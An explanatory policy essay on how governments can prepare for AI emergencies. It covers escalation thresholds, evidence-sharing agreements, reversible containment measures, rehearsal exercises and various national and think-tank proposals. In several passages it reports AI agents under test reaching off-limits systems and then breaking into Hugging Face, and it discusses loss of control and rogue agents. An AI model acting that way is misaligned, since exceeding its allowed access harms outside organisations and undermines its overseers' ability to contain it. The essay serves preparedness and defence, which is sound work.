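Partial evidence can be very useful. Suppose a quick report gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the incident is serious. If the report finds danger, a 10% probability that the danger is real rises to 50%, and even the £100 million shutdown is worth it if the remaining facts are more than two days away. If it finds no danger, the probability falls to about 1% and the minister could wait more than five months. It would therefore make sense to block the model from hospital networks today and decide on the shutdown when the report arrives tomorrow.

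Some consequences are hard to express in money. A false alarm may make companies and the public slower to respond next time. Waiting too long can also damage trust, and CNAS warns that an AI disaster could set the technology back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. CNAS argues that a wait-and-see approach will be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective safeguards take time to develop. The calculation supports acting early for cheap precautions and for harm that may grow quickly, but it does not support an expensive shutdown whenever somebody raises an alarm.

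### What to agree before an incident

Officials can make acting early much cheaper by settling five things in advance.

**Thresholds for escalation** determine when a company's engineers report an event to officials, and when officials report it to ministers. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety policies contain thresholds, but these usually describe what a model can do and commit only the developer to act. A government also needs thresholds for events. The best ones use facts observable in the first hour, such as agents reaching an outside network, rather than conclusions about a model's motives that may take weeks to establish.

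*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, lists several reversible measures officials might take first: restricting access to a model, changing its settings, pausing a service, returning to an earlier version or isolating the affected systems. Officials should know in advance who can authorise each measure and which essential services depend on the model. Even if the model is easy to switch back on, the interruption can do lasting harm, for example if a hospital has to cancel operations.

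Grundy and Sadler argue that developers and data centre operators should meet emergency officials before a crisis. A contact list is also useful before anyone knows whose system is responsible. On 16 July, an official with such a list could have sent every frontier developer the technical traces that Hugging Face had found and asked each to search its own records. If none of them had found a match, little effort would have been wasted.

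Data-sharing terms should settle who may read the records, how quickly the developer must supply them and what it may remove from them. Those readers may also need security clearance beforehand.

A developer may destroy evidence or make it unusable while containing an incident, as OpenAI did when it encrypted its research model after the July attack. An agreement could require the developer to keep an isolated copy of the model that investigators can run, along with its settings and software, and to stop automatically deleting logs as soon as the first alarm is raised.

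A simple set of thresholds might look like this:

| What people observe | Reversible first measure | Evidence to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agents reach a system that was off limits, but affect no outsider | The developer pauses the test | The agents' transcripts and a copy of the affected system |
| An unidentified AI agent attacks an outside organisation | Officials send the traces to every developer on the contact list | The victim's logs, and all developers' logs for the same period |
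| A known developer's agents are inside an outside organisation's network | The developer pauses all similar agents and cancels their credentials | The exact model version, its settings and any messages between agents |
| Agents disrupt several essential services | Officials restrict the model for 72 hours, then review the decision | Records from cloud hosts and the affected services |

The first row would have applied on about 26 May and again on 5 July, both before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Keeping the tests paused for another week would have delayed some results, but that is a small harm compared with breaking into another company.

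### Plans for an AI emergency

To help governments prepare, some researchers propose methods for deciding what a government needs, while others recommend particular powers or institutions.

| Proposal | Main idea | What it provides for technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Find out which capabilities a government would need across many different scenarios | Treats the ability to verify developers' claims as something to prepare in advance |
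| Somani and colleagues, for RAND | Prepare to detect, escalate and contain a loss of control | Shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, reporting duties and channels for employees |
| CNAS | Improve the US government's awareness, flexibility and incident response | CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) as the technical lead, and a plan to make information sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary sharing fails |
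| Chatham House, a London think tank | Draft agreements and emergency powers before they are necessary | Powers to request data quickly, emergency channels to companies and joint teams of experts |
| Open Forum | Write a dedicated AI crisis plan for Australia | Early contact with developers and experts, and information-sharing rules that cover AI computing providers |
| Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | Require Chinese developers to commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous models | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, which could serve as an early warning |

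Chatham House proposes the strongest powers for obtaining evidence. They would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, and officials could then demand data on reasonable grounds and impose temporary restrictions. Because a government could misuse these powers, Chatham House also wants courts and public scrutiny to limit them. These checks need to work as quickly as the powers themselves, or a company could dispute a request for logs until an attack was over.

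Chatham House's other main idea is to draft international agreements before there is enough political support to adopt them. The United States led the drafting of a Montreal Protocol amendment covering a group of powerful greenhouse gases years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Governments could similarly draft terms for sharing an AI developer's records across borders. A draft would save negotiating time, but investigators would not get access to the records under it until governments adopted it.

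CNAS expects voluntary sharing between developers and the US government to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. Its fallback plan for compulsory sharing would let Congress act sooner if a company refused to share. The plan would help in the first week of an incident only if the law were already in force.

The Chinese proposal deals mainly with prevention. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant buildings, as opposed to fire escapes. Developers would state which tests they will run, which results would count as dangerous and how they would respond. Officials would then have recent test results when an incident began, but they would still need the records of what happened.

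Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to find gaps in such plans. They define a capability as an action a government can take on a particular target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, they ask whether a capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Their scenarios cover AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power.

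In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Governments could draw more on existing institutions in cyber and biological emergencies. These are early results, since the team made the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. The method also does not specify when a government should act, so officials would have to set their own thresholds.

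Coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried, from helping in as many futures as possible to avoiding harm to third parties. This result may already be useful. Based on it, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with companies and allies already exist, both of which take few resources.

### What governments have done

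China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued separate guidelines for generative AI services. They define four levels of severity, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and divide incident management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Even so, Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures for preventing catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

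Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Grundy and Sadler object that officials would probably treat them as cyber incidents, which the framework defines by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. A chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon damages none of these. OpenAI's responders made a related mistake on 5 July, when they treated their agents' behaviour as a conventional security problem. Officials who put an incident in the wrong category may call the wrong experts and ask for the wrong records.

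In September 2026, the British government announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The minister for AI gave more detail on 12 October. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the government was developing its plans with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The aim is to establish quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support those affected. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

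The Budget on 28 October included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor rogue AI agents and respond to incidents (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The government also committed £165 million to AI biosecurity and a further £120 million to AISI (HM Treasury, 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). The new sums for biosecurity and agent incidents may include some of the £115 million from September.

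The new unit could give officials the staff to analyse an incident, but it will also need evidence. If an incident begins inside a developer, as one did in July, the unit will need that company's logs, and Narayan did not announce any power to obtain them. He said that the government had been working with developers and the United States to keep AISI's access to models before release, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The unit could at least consult the results of those tests on the first day of an incident.

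Narayan also announced an extension of two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. Better defences can also give investigators more time. In the waiting calculation, halving the daily harm doubles the time officials can justify spending on gathering evidence.

President Trump's AI task force has discussed a narrower measure, considering how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). But the law that supports sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December. If such a law lapses, companies may again have to ask their lawyers whether they can share evidence.

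### Rehearsing the flow of evidence

Exercises can reveal a missing contact or a legal obstacle before an incident occurs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two AI exercises with companies and other governments in 2024. It used them to write a guide, published in January 2025, that lists the specific information companies should share about an AI-related cyber incident and explains how the agency would pass it on.

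In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which it described in 2025, people playing senior US officials faced AI-enabled cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile state, another group or an uncontrolled AI was behind them. The right response depended heavily on who or what was responsible. For example, threatening a foreign government might deter a state attack but would not stop an uncontrolled AI.

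*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. This is useful practice for making political decisions. To also test how evidence reaches decision-makers, an exercise has to make the players find out who attacked them and obtain the proof.

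AI companies have been planning for worst cases, as Curi (2026) described in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. If companies and governments prepare separately, neither will learn how long it takes to move a log from one to the other. CNAS recommends regular exercises that include government, companies and nonprofits.

A realistic exercise could begin with a request for 100 transcripts. The developer's actual lawyers would decide what to release, and the organisers would secretly remove some records to see whether anyone noticed. They could then time how long a usable answer took to reach the person playing the minister. Real transcripts would make the test more demanding, but old ones from a closed investigation would carry less risk.

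### Planning for a different incident

Critics of emergency planning say, with good evidence, that governments prepare for the last crisis. Britain's influenza plans did not anticipate how COVID-19 would spread. Mengesha and colleagues note that US officials used 15 national planning scenarios to list the capabilities they needed, and 12 of those scenarios were about terrorism. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

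AI planners could easily repeat this mistake with the July attack. If they based their plans on it, they would prepare for agents escaping from a test at a large American company that knows its own systems and eventually cooperates. The next incident might involve an open-weight model running on rented computers in several countries. Calling the developer would then achieve little, because the developer would have no logs and could not switch the model off. Officials would need records from the cloud hosts, whom they might never have contacted before.

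Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible, rather than those that seem most likely. For cyberattacks, they vary whether someone intended the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the system, and whether it acts without human approval. They also recommend reviewing the scenarios whenever events reach a signpost agreed in advance. The release of an open-weight model that can break into a hardened network would be an obvious signpost.

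This method cannot remove the bias completely, because someone still has to choose which differences matter. But preparations can be useful even when the forecast behind them is wrong. Britain created its pandemic modelling group for influenza, and the group was able to start work on the coronavirus in January 2020. The influenza plan failed, but the experts already knew one another and had a route into government.
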